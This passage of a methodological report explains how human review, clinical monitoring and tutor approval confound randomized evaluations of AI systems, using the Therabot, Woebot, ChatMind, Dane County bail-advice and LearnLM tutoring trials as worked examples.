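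| | Comparison arm | AI arm | Apparent effect of the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff did not step in | 90% (mild) | 75% (mild and moderate) | -15 points |
| Staff stepped in | 45% (moderate and severe) | 30% (severe) | -15 points |
| All patients | 60% | 60% | 0 |

Comparing the two arms directly gives the correct effect, zero. Adjusting for review makes the AI appear to reduce recovery by 15 points. Random assignment balanced severity between the arms, but it could not balance severity within groups that formed later, partly because of the AI. Adjusting for review therefore brings the confounding that Bulbulia describes back into a randomized trial.

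*Implementation and reporting of causal mediation analysis in 2015*, a review of epidemiological studies, says that analysts estimating a controlled direct effect must account for common causes of the assignment and the outcome, and for common causes of the intermediate step (here, review) and the outcome. Randomizing the AI addresses only the first kind. *Causal Mediation Analysis in the Presence of Post-treatment Confounding Variables* explains that unmeasured common causes of the second kind usually remain, because nobody assigned the intermediate step at random.

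If the analysts had recorded severity at the start, they could compare patients of equal severity and average the results, provided each severity level contained both reviewed and unreviewed patients in both arms. Distress during the conversation is harder to handle. It influences both the staff's decision and, in most real cases, the outcome, so leaving it out biases the estimate. But the AI also influences distress, so an ordinary regression that adjusts for it removes any benefit the AI brings by calming people down.

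### What weighting assumes

*Inverse probability weighting* can handle such variables. To estimate how an AI system would have done if nobody had stepped in, analysts follow each conversation only until a reviewer intervenes. From the logs, they estimate how likely each remaining conversation was to be left alone, given what the reviewer could see at the time. They then give more weight to those that were unlikely to be left alone. If a reviewer steps into three out of four conversations with very distressed patients, the fourth gets a weight of 4, so that it also represents the other three.

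One of the method's assumptions is *positivity*, which means that every kind of case had some chance of being reviewed and some chance of being left alone. In the example above, staff stepped in for every severe patient, so none was left alone for the analysts to give more weight. Another assumption is *conditional exchangeability*, which means that, among cases that look the same in the records, whether the reviewer stepped in was unrelated to how the case would have turned out. It fails if the reviewer noticed something missing from the log, such as a worrying tone of voice. *Sampling weighting strategies in causal mediation analysis* notes that assumptions about unmeasured common causes may fail even when researchers assign the treatment at random.

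The analysis also assumes *consistency*, meaning that an unreviewed case has the same outcome it would have had if the evaluators had turned review off. *Mediation Analysis With Intermediate Confounding* lists this among the standard assumptions, along with the requirement that one person's treatment does not affect another's outcome. Consistency is doubtful here because the observer effect can change a conversation even if the clinician never intervenes. Weighting such conversations estimates outcomes when a clinician watches without intervening, which may differ from outcomes when no one is watching.

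Weighting can work very well in simulations, where researchers know the true answer. In *Prediction under interventions* (2023), Keogh and Van Geloven test how well analysts can judge a risk model's predictions for untreated patients when many patients received treatment. In one set of simulations, an analysis of only the untreated patients got the ratio of observed to expected events wrong by 0.227. With weighting, the error was 0.002. For predictions about patients who were always treated, the simpler analysis had an error of only 0.006.

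*A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026) considers the same method for a model that predicts risk under continuing treatment, but the data supported neither positivity nor conditional exchangeability, which weighting requires. The main validation instead assumed that the estimated treatment effects were correct, which makes it partly circular.

Detailed software logs make conditional exchangeability more plausible in some AI evaluations. But positivity fails if the software sends every answer above a fixed threshold to review. Where an error would do no harm, evaluators can have the software skip review for a random tenth of those answers, so that they know the exact probability of review.

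Without any of these assumptions, analysts can still calculate limits on the AI's effect. In the earlier example, 62 of the AI's 100 answers were right without changes and the reviewer rewrote 15. If nobody had scored the original versions of those 15, the AI's success rate without review could be anywhere from 62% to 77%, and its effect anywhere from 2 to 17 points, a range that includes the true value of 6. The range is as wide as the share of answers the reviewer rewrote, so the method is more informative when the reviewer rewrites few answers.

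### Predictions that people act on

A check can also distort the measured accuracy of an AI system when the system's own output triggers the check. Suppose a hospital's model flags 100 patients as likely to return within 30 days, and 40 of them would return without a call. Nurses call all 100 and prevent 10 returns. The measured share of correct flags falls from 40% to 30%, although the model's predictions have not changed. A safety monitor that flags dangerous conversations would lose measured accuracy in the same way if staff acted on its warnings.

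Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2024) describe this bias for readmission models in *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms*. When clinicians tend to treat the patients whom the model rates as high risk, its high-risk predictions look less accurate than they are and its low-risk predictions look more accurate. Researchers used to call these treatments "confounding medical interventions", but Feng and colleagues prefer "interfering" because the predictions are not a confounder in the strict sense. In *Performance metrics for intervention-triggering prediction models do not reflect an expected reduction*, Schuler, Bhardwaj and Liu (2020) conclude that evaluations of such models without data on interventions either estimate nothing meaningful, rest on strong assumptions, or give only best-case limits.

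Chen, Sjoding and Wiens (2025), in *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention*, look for a way to use all the data from a randomized trial. They note that hospitals often use a fixed risk-score cut-off to decide who gets follow-up, which rules out inverse probability weighting. A trial that gives follow-up calls to a random group solves this problem, because the patients without calls show how accurate the model is when nobody intervenes. But the usual analysis ignores everyone who got a call.

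They measure accuracy by the *AUROC*, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who returns above one who does not. Guessing gives 0.5. A simple way to use all the data is to calculate the AUROC separately in each group and average the two. Chen and colleagues prove that this average is biased by an amount that depends on how good the model is and on how its ranking relates to the effect of the calls. The average can rank a worse model above a better one. If a model gives its highest scores to the patients whom calls help most, those patients stay out of hospital and the model's warnings look mistaken.

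Chen and colleagues reweight the patients who got a call in two ways. The first uses the patients without calls to estimate each called patient's chance of returning if nobody had called. A patient with a 30% chance counts as 0.3 of a person who would return and 0.7 of a person who would not, before the weights are scaled. This method ignores whether the called patients actually returned. The second starts from their actual outcomes and corrects for the estimated effect of the call. Chen and colleagues average the two AUROC estimates and combine the result with the AUROC from the patients without calls, in proportion to the size of each group.

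They applied the method to a trial of 1,518 patients at Michigan Medicine, a university hospital system that wanted to know whether a newer model from the software company Epic predicted readmission better than an older score called LACE. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the usual analysis needed more than 1,000 patients, of whom 423 had received no call. The reweighted analysis needed about 200 patients in total, and the simple average, despite its bias, needed almost 500.

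The Michigan figures measure how easily each method detects a difference. They are a weaker test of accuracy because nobody knows what would have happened to the called patients without a call. A better test used data on 15,806 urinary infections, each of which laboratories had tested against several antibiotics. The researchers could therefore simulate randomly assigning one of two antibiotics and still know the result for the other. Reweighting ranked the models more accurately than the usual analysis in samples of up to 1,000, though its advantage shrank as samples grew. The simple average ranked them less accurately than the usual analysis. Reweighting depends on good estimates of each patient's risk and of the effect of the call, which a small trial may not provide.

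### AI advice to judges

In many evaluations, the AI only advises the person who makes the decision. Kosuke Imai and colleagues developed a framework for such cases around a randomized trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, first analysed in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020). A judge there decides whether to release an arrested person on a signature or require cash bail. In about half of the cases, chosen at random, the judge also saw risk scores and a recommendation from an algorithm called the Public Safety Assessment.

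Nobody knows how the people given cash bail would have behaved if released on a signature, so it is hard to tell whether the advice improved the judge's decisions. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions*, address this using random assignment. It makes the share of people who would cause no trouble if released the same in both arms. Some of these people are released and the rest are given cash bail unnecessarily, but the researchers can identify only those who are released. If the share released without trouble is 3 percentage points higher with the advice, the share given unnecessary bail must be 3 points lower. The researchers can therefore calculate the change in mistaken decisions without knowing how many mistakes the judge made in either arm.

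The advice did not significantly improve the judge's accuracy. In the longer preprint, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) report that the judge's decisions matched the recommendation in about 70% of cases when the judge had not seen it and 75% when the judge had. The judge imposed cash bail about equally often without the advice (25.2%) and with it (25.6%). The trial had no arm in which the algorithm decided alone, so the researchers could only calculate limits on how well it would do. Those limits were narrow enough to show that the algorithm alone would do worse than the judge, mainly because it would require unnecessary bail more often.

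The whole method assumes that the advice affects what people do after the hearing only through the judge's decision. With *d* for the decision and the first number showing whether the judge saw the advice, the assumption is

Y(0, d) = Y(1, d)

Ben-Michael and colleagues note that a judge could violate this assumption by telling the arrested person about the recommendation and so changing that person's behaviour. An added check can violate it too. Dane County judges can also order monitoring, drug tests or stay-away orders, which the 2024 preprint mentions but leaves out of the analysis. If the advice led the judge to order monitoring more often, two people who were both released would be treated differently depending on the arm.

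For example, suppose the judge releases the same 75 of every 100 people in both arms, and 15 of them miss a court date in the arm without advice. In the arm with advice, the judge also orders monitoring, and only 9 miss one. The method would count 6 fewer mistaken releases and, because 6 more people were released without trouble, 6 fewer cases of unnecessary bail. The judge's error rate would seem to fall by 12 points even though every decision about bail was the same. Monitoring could also raise the apparent error rate by bringing more violations to the court's attention.

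The assumption still holds when the check happens before the decision. If a clerk corrects errors in the recommendation before the judge sees it, the clerk's work affects the outcome only through the decision, although the result then reflects the algorithm and the clerk together. The assumption breaks when the check comes after the decision and differs between the arms, for example if a senior doctor re-examines patients only when an AI helped with their diagnosis.

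### The sample a factorial trial needs

A *factorial design* avoids most of these assumptions by assigning both the AI and the review at random, which fills all four cells of the table. *Combining factorial and multi-arm multi-stage platform designs to evaluate multiple interventions efficiently* describes the usual analysis, which compares everyone who got one treatment with everyone who did not, whatever else they received. If the two treatments do not interact, this design can test both with the sample size that a two-arm trial needs to test one.

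When the AI and review do interact, this analysis averages the AI's effects with and without review. In the invented example, it would estimate the AI's effect at 4 points, halfway between 6 points without review and 2 points with it. No user would get exactly that benefit unless review happened half the time. For this reason, *Reporting of Factorial Randomized Trials Extension of the CONSORT 2010 Statement* recommends that researchers state how the estimand treats the other factor.

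Detecting the interaction itself takes far more data. The table shows how many tasks each comparison needs for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, if each task goes to only one cell:

| Comparison | True difference | Tasks needed in total |
|---|---|---|
| AI with review against neither | 12 points | about 480 |
| AI alone against neither | 6 points | about 2,030 |
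| Average effect of the AI across all four cells | 4 points | about 4,300 |
| Interaction between AI and review | 4 points | about 17,200 |

The last two rows concern differences of the same size, but the interaction needs four times as many tasks. The average effect is the mean of two estimates, one with review and one without, which cancels part of their random error. The interaction is the difference between those two estimates, so their errors add up. *Urgently seeking efficiency and sustainability of clinical trials in global health* also reports that when treatments interact, a trial commonly needs to be four times the size of a comparable two-arm trial.

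Separating two effects requires a large sample even when they don't interact. *Sample size requirements for separating out the effects of combination treatments* compares factorial trials with trials that test only a combination of two drugs against standard treatment. If each drug accounts for between 35% and 65% of the combined effect, a factorial trial needs about eight times the sample of a combination-only trial to have an 80% chance of detecting both drugs' effects.

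Enrolling 17,200 patients is usually infeasible. With test questions, the main constraint is reviewer time, since half the tasks must be reviewed, which takes about 290 hours at two minutes each. Evaluators can reduce that time by using the same questions in all four cells, which removes random differences in difficulty between cells. If they only need to know what the AI adds without review, they can leave out the fourth cell and add an unreviewed AI arm to the original two, with about 1,000 tasks in each arm.

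## A therapy chatbot whose conversations were watched by staff

The first randomized trial of a therapy chatbot built on generative AI had no arm in which the chatbot worked without staff review. Michael Heinz, Nicholas Jacobson and colleagues at Dartmouth College published it in the journal *NEJM AI* in March 2025. Their chatbot, Therabot, composes its own replies using a language model, which the team trained on conversations they had written to resemble cognitive behavioural therapy. According to their own Center for Technology and Behavioral Health, they recruited 210 adults through advertisements on Meta's platforms. The participants had symptoms of depression or generalized anxiety, or a high risk of an eating disorder, and many had more than one of these.

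The researchers randomly assigned 106 people to Therabot and 104 to a waiting list. The app prompted the Therabot group to talk to it every day for four weeks, and participants could keep using it without prompts for another four. The waitlist group got Therabot after eight weeks, according to Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025). All participants rated their own symptoms.

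*GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*, an appraisal on the mental health research blog The Mental Elf, gives the paper's main results. Cohen's *d* is the difference between the arms' means in standard deviations, and 0.8 is considered large by a common rule of thumb.

| Outcome | After 4 weeks | After 8 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Depression, average fall on a scale of 0 to 27 (PHQ-9) | Therabot 6.13, waitlist 2.63 | Therabot 7.93, waitlist 4.22 |
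| Anxiety, *d* (95% confidence interval) | 0.84 (0.38 to 1.30) | 0.79 (0.32 to 1.26) |
| Weight concerns, *d* (95% confidence interval) | 0.82 (0.26 to 1.37) | 0.63 (0.07 to 1.18) |

Therabot's users improved more than the waitlist group on all three measures, though the intervals for anxiety and weight concerns are wide. The figures publicized in Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* were larger, with average reductions of 51% in depression symptoms, 31% in anxiety and 19% in weight and body-image concerns. These are changes within the Therabot group, and some of that improvement would have happened anyway. After eight weeks, depression scores in the waitlist group had fallen more than half as much as in the Therabot group.

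Jacobson also described the results as comparable to "gold-standard cognitive therapy" with outpatient providers. The trial had no arm with a human therapist, so that comparison relies on studies of other patients.

### What the Therabot group had besides a chatbot

Trained staff read all of Therabot's replies after the chatbot had sent them, so they could not stop a bad reply from reaching a participant and could only contact the person afterwards. They did so 13 times to correct inappropriate replies, such as medical advice, and stepped in another 15 times over safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts.

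Hepburn's *The Generative AI Therapy Chatbot Will See You Now* describes a separate model that checked conversations with Therabot for signs of danger. When the model found any, a flashing button offered a direct connection to emergency and crisis lines, and a member of the care team called or texted the participant to assess the risk and arrange further care if needed. Therabot kept talking to the participant in the meantime.

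According to The Mental Elf, the researchers recognised the risk of unequal contact and planned equivalent contact where they could. But they could hardly have equalised the reading and correcting, because the waitlist group had no chatbot conversations. That group also had no equivalent of the 15 safety interventions, so the interventions do not show whether Therabot made crises more or less common.

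Participants in the Therabot group probably knew that staff were reading their conversations, since consent forms normally disclose this and anyone who got a correction would have found out. Knowing this could help people who feel safer with a clinician in the background, or it could make people more guarded. Jacobson told Hepburn that participants felt they could let their guard down because the chatbot would not judge them, but the trial had no unwatched group to compare them with.

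The two groups also had different expectations. People who answered an advertisement for the study either got the new treatment or learned that they had to wait for it. Hope may have improved the first group's mood and disappointment may have lowered the second's, and either could also have influenced how people filled in the questionnaires. Veeva, a software company that republishes trial registry entries, lists the trial as single-blind, but the participants were not blinded. They knew whether they had the app, and they supplied the scores.

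Psychologist Linda Michaels, who chairs the Psychotherapy Action Network, raised a broader objection in *Therabot Study Flawed and Biased*, a letter to the editor published by MindSite News. She noted that Therabot's developer had run the study and that the control group did nothing. She argued that talking about one's problems usually helps, even if the listener is a pet or a journal, so a diary might have produced part of Therabot's advantage. The trial can't rule this out, and the researchers' own centre says future studies should include an active control condition.

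The Mental Elf adds that about 27% of participants were already receiving other treatment. Random assignment should have balanced this between the groups at the start, but a call from the care team might later have led someone to see a therapist or doctor.

### How much could 28 staff contacts explain?

A rough calculation, which is not part of the published trial, can limit the effect of the staff contacts. Their contribution to the average result is

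share of people contacted × average benefit to each person contacted

After four weeks, depression scores had fallen by 3.5 points more in the Therabot group than in the waitlist group. The staff contacts would look most important if each one reached a different person before the four-week questionnaire. In that case, if they were spread evenly over the 106 people, they would have reached 26% of them.

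The contacts may instead have been concentrated among people with depression, the group that the depression result covers. About 142 of the 210 participants had depression at the start, or roughly 71 in each arm. If the 28 contacts each went to a different one of the 71 in the chatbot arm, the share contacted is 39%. The table uses a benefit of 5 points because the researchers treat a fall of that size as clinically meaningful.

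| Assumption | Contacts spread evenly | All contacts among people with depression |
|---|---|---|
| Only the 15 safety contacts helped, by 5 points each | 0.7 points (20% of the effect) | 1.1 points (30%) |
| All 28 contacts helped, by 5 points each | 1.3 points (38%) | 2.0 points (56%) |
| Benefit per contact needed to explain the whole effect | 13.3 points | 8.9 points |

To explain the whole effect, each staff contact would have had to lower a user's score by more than 6.13 points, the average Therabot user's total improvement. A phone call is unlikely to help that much, and a message correcting some medical advice is even less likely to. The contacts could plausibly explain anywhere from almost none of the effect to a fifth of it, or about half under generous assumptions. This is a judgement about plausible benefits, not a mathematical limit, because scores can fall by up to 27 points.

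The same method cannot put an upper limit on the effect of being watched. Staff contacted at most 28 people, but they read the replies sent to everyone who used the chatbot, so the share in the formula is close to 1 and barely reduces the result. If knowing that a clinician was reading lowered each person's score by one point, it would account for 29% of the effect, and an average of 3.5 points would account for all of it. The number of interventions gives no information about this benefit, which could also be zero or negative. The effect of expectation is equally hard to limit, for the same reason.

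### Chatbots compared with other chatbots

A comparison arm that also has a chatbot removes much of this uncertainty. *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health* (Campellone, Flom and colleagues, 2025) compared two versions of Woebot, a self-help chatbot whose maker employed all the researchers. The ordinary version followed rules and a script. In the other, language models composed parts of the conversation. The researchers randomly assigned 81 people to the generative version and 79 to the rules-based one for two weeks. Neither the participants nor the study's statistician knew who had which version.

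The blinding seems to have worked. In the generative group, 66% identified their version correctly, compared with 34% in the rules-based group. If everyone chose between the same two answers, about two thirds of each group believed they had the generative version. Their guesses were therefore unrelated to the version they had, so expectations should have been similar in both groups.

Both arms also had much of the same safety monitoring. Software checked everything participants typed for signs that they might harm themselves or others, and offered them helplines if it found any. The researchers also monitored adverse events in both arms. Only the generative arm had automatic filters on the language model's output, which a fixed script does not need. Staff read all 2,207 generated replies, but only after the trial, when their reading could no longer affect participants' experience.

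The two versions did about equally well. Average satisfaction was 23.5 out of 32 with the generative version and 24 with the rules-based one, and participants felt an equally strong bond with the chatbot at the end. When the chatbot described users' problems back to them, users confirmed the description in 98% of cases with the generative version, compared with 69% with the rules-based one. No participant in either arm had a serious adverse event.

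The trial was too small to detect modest differences between the versions and did not measure symptoms. Because every participant used a chatbot, even a perfect trial of this design would show only what generative AI adds to a scripted one. All the generated replies passed the safety review, but this result applies to the language models and their filters together. Campellone and colleagues suggest a follow-up study that removes the safeguards layer by layer to measure what each contributes.

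Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, measured symptoms. They recruited 185 adults who were not in psychiatric treatment and analysed 147 of them. For three weeks, 44 people used ChatMind, a chatbot designed for a brief form of talking therapy, and 60 talked to ChatGPT as if it were a therapy chatbot. The other 43 only filled in questionnaires. All participants knew which group they were in.

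No staff read the conversations as part of the treatment in either chatbot arm. The safety measures were automatic, though not identical:

| Trial | Arm | Safety monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Therabot | Therabot | Crisis detection, staff reading all replies, calls and texts from staff |
| | Waitlist | No conversations to monitor |
| Woebot | Generative | Detection of concerning language, adverse-event monitoring, output filters, review of replies after the trial |
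| | Rules-based | Detection of concerning language, adverse-event monitoring |
| Three-arm trial | ChatMind | Crisis detection that redirected people to helplines |
| | ChatGPT | ChatGPT's built-in safeguards |
| | Assessment only | No conversations to monitor |

Depression scores fell by 2.67 points more with ChatMind (*d* = 0.47) and 2.47 points more with ChatGPT (*d* = 0.44) than in the assessment-only group, measured on the same scale as in the Therabot trial. The ChatGPT result came from an exploratory analysis not planned in advance. Neither chatbot produced a significant improvement in anxiety, well-being or a second measure of depression.

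The difference between the two chatbots was only 0.19 points. Both groups had a chatbot to talk to and some reason to expect a benefit, so this comparison comes closer to isolating the effect of ChatMind's therapeutic design. But the confidence interval runs from 2.6 points in ChatMind's favour to 2.2 points in ChatGPT's, so the result is compatible with a difference almost as large as either chatbot's advantage over no treatment.

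Dropout weakens the evidence further. Kuta and colleagues write that between 60% and 65% of each group completed the final survey. That is hard to reconcile with their table of participants, which lists 66% of the ChatMind group as dropouts, compared with 47% of the ChatGPT group and 44% of the controls.

The ChatMind trial is still relevant to Therabot, because people who used ChatMind did better than people who got no treatment, even though staff didn't read the conversations. The advantage of 2.67 points is about three quarters of Therabot's 3.5. This makes it less likely that supervision produced most of Therabot's effect, but the trials differed in their participants, chatbots and length of treatment. ChatMind's advantage could also come from expectation, since the people who only filled in questionnaires knew they were getting no treatment.

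ReachMD's *Conversational AI Agent Eases Psychiatric Symptoms In Randomized Trial* (2026) describes a trial among university students that compared a conversational AI platform with face-to-face group therapy and a waiting list. After 12 weeks, students using the AI had lower anxiety scores than those in group therapy. Group therapy is a harder comparison than a waiting list because it is also a treatment, but the two groups differed in nearly everything else, including privacy, scheduling and the presence of other students.

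### When monitoring is a duty

Simply removing the staff to answer these objections would be unsafe, because people in a depression trial may become suicidal and a generative chatbot can reply in ways its developers did not foresee. Heinz said after the trial that "no generative AI agent is ready to operate fully autonomously" in mental health, and that a study team must be able to step in, possibly right away. Hepburn reports that he and his colleagues consider oversight necessary because nobody can fully explain how such models produce their replies.

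Researchers who accept this duty can monitor every arm, or they can limit their claims to a supervised chatbot.

Staff can monitor every arm only if people in the comparison arm also write something. A scripted chatbot would suit this better than the diary discussed earlier, because it would produce replies that staff could correct. Staff would read the conversations in both arms and follow the same rules for calling people, and the researchers would report the number of calls in each arm.

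Researchers could also vary the amount of monitoring above a safe minimum. Everyone would keep the automatic crisis detection and a clinician on call, and staff would read all the conversations of a random half. To study awareness separately, staff could read everyone's conversations and tell everyone so at the start, but remind only a random half each week. Neither design deceives anyone or leaves a person in crisis without help, although in the first design some bad replies would go uncorrected in the half without full reading.

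Such trials would have to be large to detect a small effect of being watched. If depression scores varied as much as they did in the Therabot trial, a simple comparison would need more than 1,100 people for an 80% chance of detecting a one-point effect, but fewer than 100 for a 3.5-point effect.

Lighter monitoring may be enough for people at lower risk. In *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot*, Graupensperger, Ward and colleagues (2026) used software to monitor the conversations of 125 people for two weeks. Clinicians reviewed each flagged conversation within two hours. None of the 10 alerts led to a call, so staff could not have changed the outcomes by contacting people about them, though awareness of the monitoring might have. The researchers had excluded anyone with recent suicidal thoughts, so the same arrangement might lead to many more calls in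 a trial like Therabot's. Their report is still a useful model because it gives the trigger, the response time and what staff did about each alert.

Supervision also varies widely between studies. *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots*, a 2026 scoping review, describes Therabot's human oversight as the most rigorous in the studies it covers. Most of the other studies reported no human monitoring while people used the chatbot. Pooling these studies to estimate the effect of "AI therapy" would mix supervised chatbots with unsupervised ones.

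If the claim is limited to a supervised chatbot, no new trial is needed, but the supervision has to continue in ordinary use. Therabot's users sent an average of 260 messages each. If about 100 people used it and each message got one reply, staff read some 26,000 replies and stepped in about once per 930. At ten seconds a reply, that is 72 hours of reading. For 100,000 users it would be 72,000 hours, and a company would be tempted to check only a sample of replies, but the trial did not test a chatbot supervised that way.

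Heinz and Jacobson still call for clinician oversight and have founded a company to bring Therabot into use under clinical monitoring standards. No results from a later Therabot trial had appeared by July 2026, when Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026) reported that several were finishing or about to start in different clinical settings. A month later, Therabot was still available only in approved research studies, according to Valley News' *Can a chatbot be a responsible therapist* (2026), while the public could already download other apps marketed as AI therapists.

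## AI tutors and AI doctors supervised by people

Staff in the Therabot trial read the chatbot's replies after participants had seen them. In a school trial of an AI maths tutor, a human tutor had to approve each message before a student could read it. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team, Google and Eedi, 2025) describes this trial of 165 students aged 13 to 15 at five UK secondary schools. LearnLM is a version of the Gemini language model that Google trained for teaching. Eedi runs an online maths platform whose multiple-choice questions link each wrong answer to a particular misconception.

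The trial ran for seven weeks in May and June 2025 and assigned students at random in two stages. The researchers first assigned 91 students to written hints and 74 to tutoring by text chat. Then, each time a student in the tutoring group got the first question of a short unit wrong, the platform chose at random between a human tutor working alone and LearnLM supervised by a human tutor. A student could therefore get both kinds of tutoring, and the same 17 tutors provided both, often within the same hour.

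In a LearnLM session, the model drafted each message and the tutor approved, edited or replaced it. Tutors were supposed to send only messages they would have been happy to write themselves. Tutors knew which kind of session they were in. Students knew from the consent process that their tutors might use AI, but the chat looked the same in both kinds of session, so students' expectations should have been similar in both.

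| Students who, after the help, ... | Written hint | Human tutor alone | LearnLM with a tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| corrected their original mistake | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| got at least one question in the unit right | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| got the first question on the next topic right | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

The two kinds of tutoring did about equally well within a unit. On the next topic, supervised LearnLM led by 5.5 percentage points, with a 95% credible interval from -1.4 to 12.4. Given the data and the assumptions of the analysis, the true difference has a 95% probability of being in that range. The researchers estimated a 93.6% probability that supervised LearnLM did better, which is suggestive but does not rule out the possibility of no difference.

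The size of LearnLM's lead also depends on which sessions are counted. For this outcome, the researchers included a session only if the student went on to the next unit the same day. Students did so after 376 of 504 human sessions (75%) and 328 of 467 LearnLM sessions (70%). If struggling students were more likely to stop after a LearnLM session, those who continued would be a stronger group and would make LearnLM look better. Dividing the correct answers by all sessions gives 46.9% for LearnLM and 46.0% for human tutors, a gap of only 0.9 percentage points. This rough calculation penalizes longer sessions because it counts students who ran out of time as failures. The difference in continuation rates could also be due to chance.

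### What the tutors changed

LearnLM drafted 3,617 messages. Tutors sent 2,691 of them unchanged (74.4%) and edited or rewrote the other 926. About 8% of these changes affected only one or two characters, usually an emoji, so the researchers also report that 76.4% of drafts needed little or no editing.

The pace of the conversation was the most common reason for a change, at 44.3%. The researchers had told LearnLM to teach in a Socratic style, asking questions that lead students to find their own mistakes. LearnLM often kept asking questions after a student had understood the point or lost patience. Another 33.6% of the changes clarified facts or context, and 19.5% adjusted the tone.

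The share of unchanged messages makes LearnLM look more independent than it was. It wrote about eight drafts for each session in the analysis, or somewhat fewer if some drafts came from sessions the researchers excluded. At that rate, tutors changed about two messages in an average session. If the changes were spread at random, only about one session in ten would have had none. The true share of unedited sessions is probably higher, because the larger edits tended to come at the end of conversations, according to *AI in Education #7*, an Eedi newsletter by one of the company's founders.

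After the trial, tutors found five factual errors and nothing harmful in LearnLM's drafts. The researchers report an error rate of 0.1%, which is five errors in all 3,617 drafts. But the tutors seem to have searched only the 926 drafts they had changed, where the rate was 0.5%. If a tutor overlooked an error and approved the draft, that draft would have been left out of the search, so the published rate may be too low.

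### Two cells out of four

The tutoring arms differed in who wrote the messages and whether a tutor reviewed them first. The trial tested two of the four possible combinations. The figures are success rates on the next topic.

| | Sent without review | Reviewed by a tutor first |
|---|---|---|
| Human tutor writes | 60.7% | Not tested |
| LearnLM writes | Not tested | 66.2% |

As in the earlier two-by-two examples, these two results cannot separate the effect of the AI from the effect of the review, or show how well LearnLM would teach alone.

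Review probably raised LearnLM's score, because experienced teachers could replace anything they disliked. If so, 66.2% is too high an estimate for LearnLM without supervision. But the edits may also have done some harm. Bibi Groot of Eedi, who co-led the research with Google's Kevin McKee, suspects that LearnLM did well because it made students reason through their mistakes, while human tutors tended to diagnose and fix them quickly. Many of the tutors' edits cut this questioning short. In one example, LearnLM asked a student with the right answer to explain why it was right, and the tutor replaced the question with an explanation. That may have spared the student frustration, but may also have removed the part of the lesson that helps with the next topic.

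Other differences between the arms probably widened the gap in LearnLM's favour. Students had longer conversations with supervised LearnLM than with human tutors, as Groot said in Black Enterprise's *AI Tutors, With A Little Human Help, Offer 'Reliable' Instruction, Study Finds* (2026). In a simulation after the trial, with some tutors playing the students, supervised sessions averaged 5.1 minutes and ordinary ones 3.9. Extra time on a problem could help a student regardless of who writes the messages. LearnLM also received a description of the student's likely misconception and a predicted quiz score. Groot said that human tutors don't usually start a session with a student's full history and would find it too much to take in. A short summary might have helped them, but the trial did not test one.

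The trial could equally be described as a test of a writing aid for human tutors. Stanford SCALE's *Research Notes* compares it with a trial of Tutor CoPilot, which offers tutors three replies to choose from or edit. Among 1,000 primary-school students, those whose tutors had this tool were 4 percentage points more likely to master a topic. In both trials the AI made suggestions and a human decided what to send. Yet Stanford SCALE takes the LearnLM result to suggest AI can be a reliable teaching tool "on its own". Eedi was more accurate in its own press release, where it attributed the result to AI tutoring with a "human in the loop".

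In the simulation, one tutor could handle about 41 sessions an hour when supervising the AI, compared with 35 when working alone, and the estimated cost per session fell from £1.00 to £0.86. Much larger savings would require tutors to stop approving every message. Eedi plans to let the AI run independently and alert a human when a conversation goes wrong, but the trial did not test this. The British government wants to offer AI tutoring to up to 450,000 disadvantaged children a year in England. Chantler-Hicks (2026) notes in *DfE's AI tutoring plan prompt calls for more research* that it is unclear how involved human tutors will be.

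There is little evidence about AI tutors working without a human reviewer. In *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12*, Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues (2026) found only 20 papers with strong causal evidence among more than 800 on AI in schools. In one relevant experiment, reported in News Anyway's *AI maths tutor keeps sixth formers working harder* (2026), University of Cambridge researchers randomly assigned 149 students aged 16 to 18 to a human tutor, a web search engine or Khanmigo Lite, an AI tutor that apparently had no human reviewer.

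The students with human tutors attempted the most questions. Afterwards, 5.8% of them felt stressed, compared with 19.2% of those with the AI tutor, who also reported working harder. This resembles the pacing problem that LearnLM's supervisors kept correcting. But the experiment was a single session at one college, and the reported results do not include success on a later topic.

A trial planned for 2027 will compare Google's Guided Learning mode with ordinary homework support for students aged 13 and 14. The Education Endowment Foundation's *EEF launches three landmark studies* mentions no tutor who approves the AI's messages. The trial may therefore measure what an unsupervised AI tutor adds to homework, but it has no arm with a human tutor.

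### Tutors who taught in both arms

Three of the five tutors interviewed said they had learned from supervising LearnLM. One had started asking students why they chose an answer, where before she had mainly tried to spot the misconception herself. According to Eedi's newsletter, some tutors also used the AI's analogies and metaphors in their own teaching. The same tutors taught the human sessions, so some students in those sessions may have benefited indirectly from LearnLM.

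This is *crossover*, in which one arm's treatment, or what people learned from it, passes into another arm. The LearnLM Team acknowledge that it may have shrunk the measured difference. If a quarter of LearnLM's advantage had passed into the human sessions, the true lead would be 5.5 / 0.75 = 7.3 points. The credible interval would widen by the same factor, to between -1.9 and 16.5 points, so the estimated advantage would be larger but no more certain.

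Students could also carry what they learned from one kind of session to the other. A student who learned from LearnLM to check each step might do the same after a session with a human tutor, which would also shrink the gap.

The tutors' feelings about the two kinds of session could have had the opposite effect. One tutor said she had become "disappointed" when she got a session without the AI's suggestions. If tutors put less effort into those sessions, the human arm would do worse and LearnLM's lead would be too large. No one measured how much tutors learned or how their motivation changed, so the net effect is unknown.

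Researchers could use the trial's records to compare each tutor's unassisted sessions before and after the tutor first supervised LearnLM, and to check whether tutors asked more Socratic questions as the weeks went on. The evidence would not be conclusive, because tutors might have improved with practice anyway.

A new trial could prevent this crossover by keeping each tutor in one arm. But with only 17 tutors, chance differences in teaching skill between the arms could easily be as large as the effect of the AI. Using the same tutors in both arms avoids that problem, which is a good reason for the design despite the crossover.

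### The trials that followed

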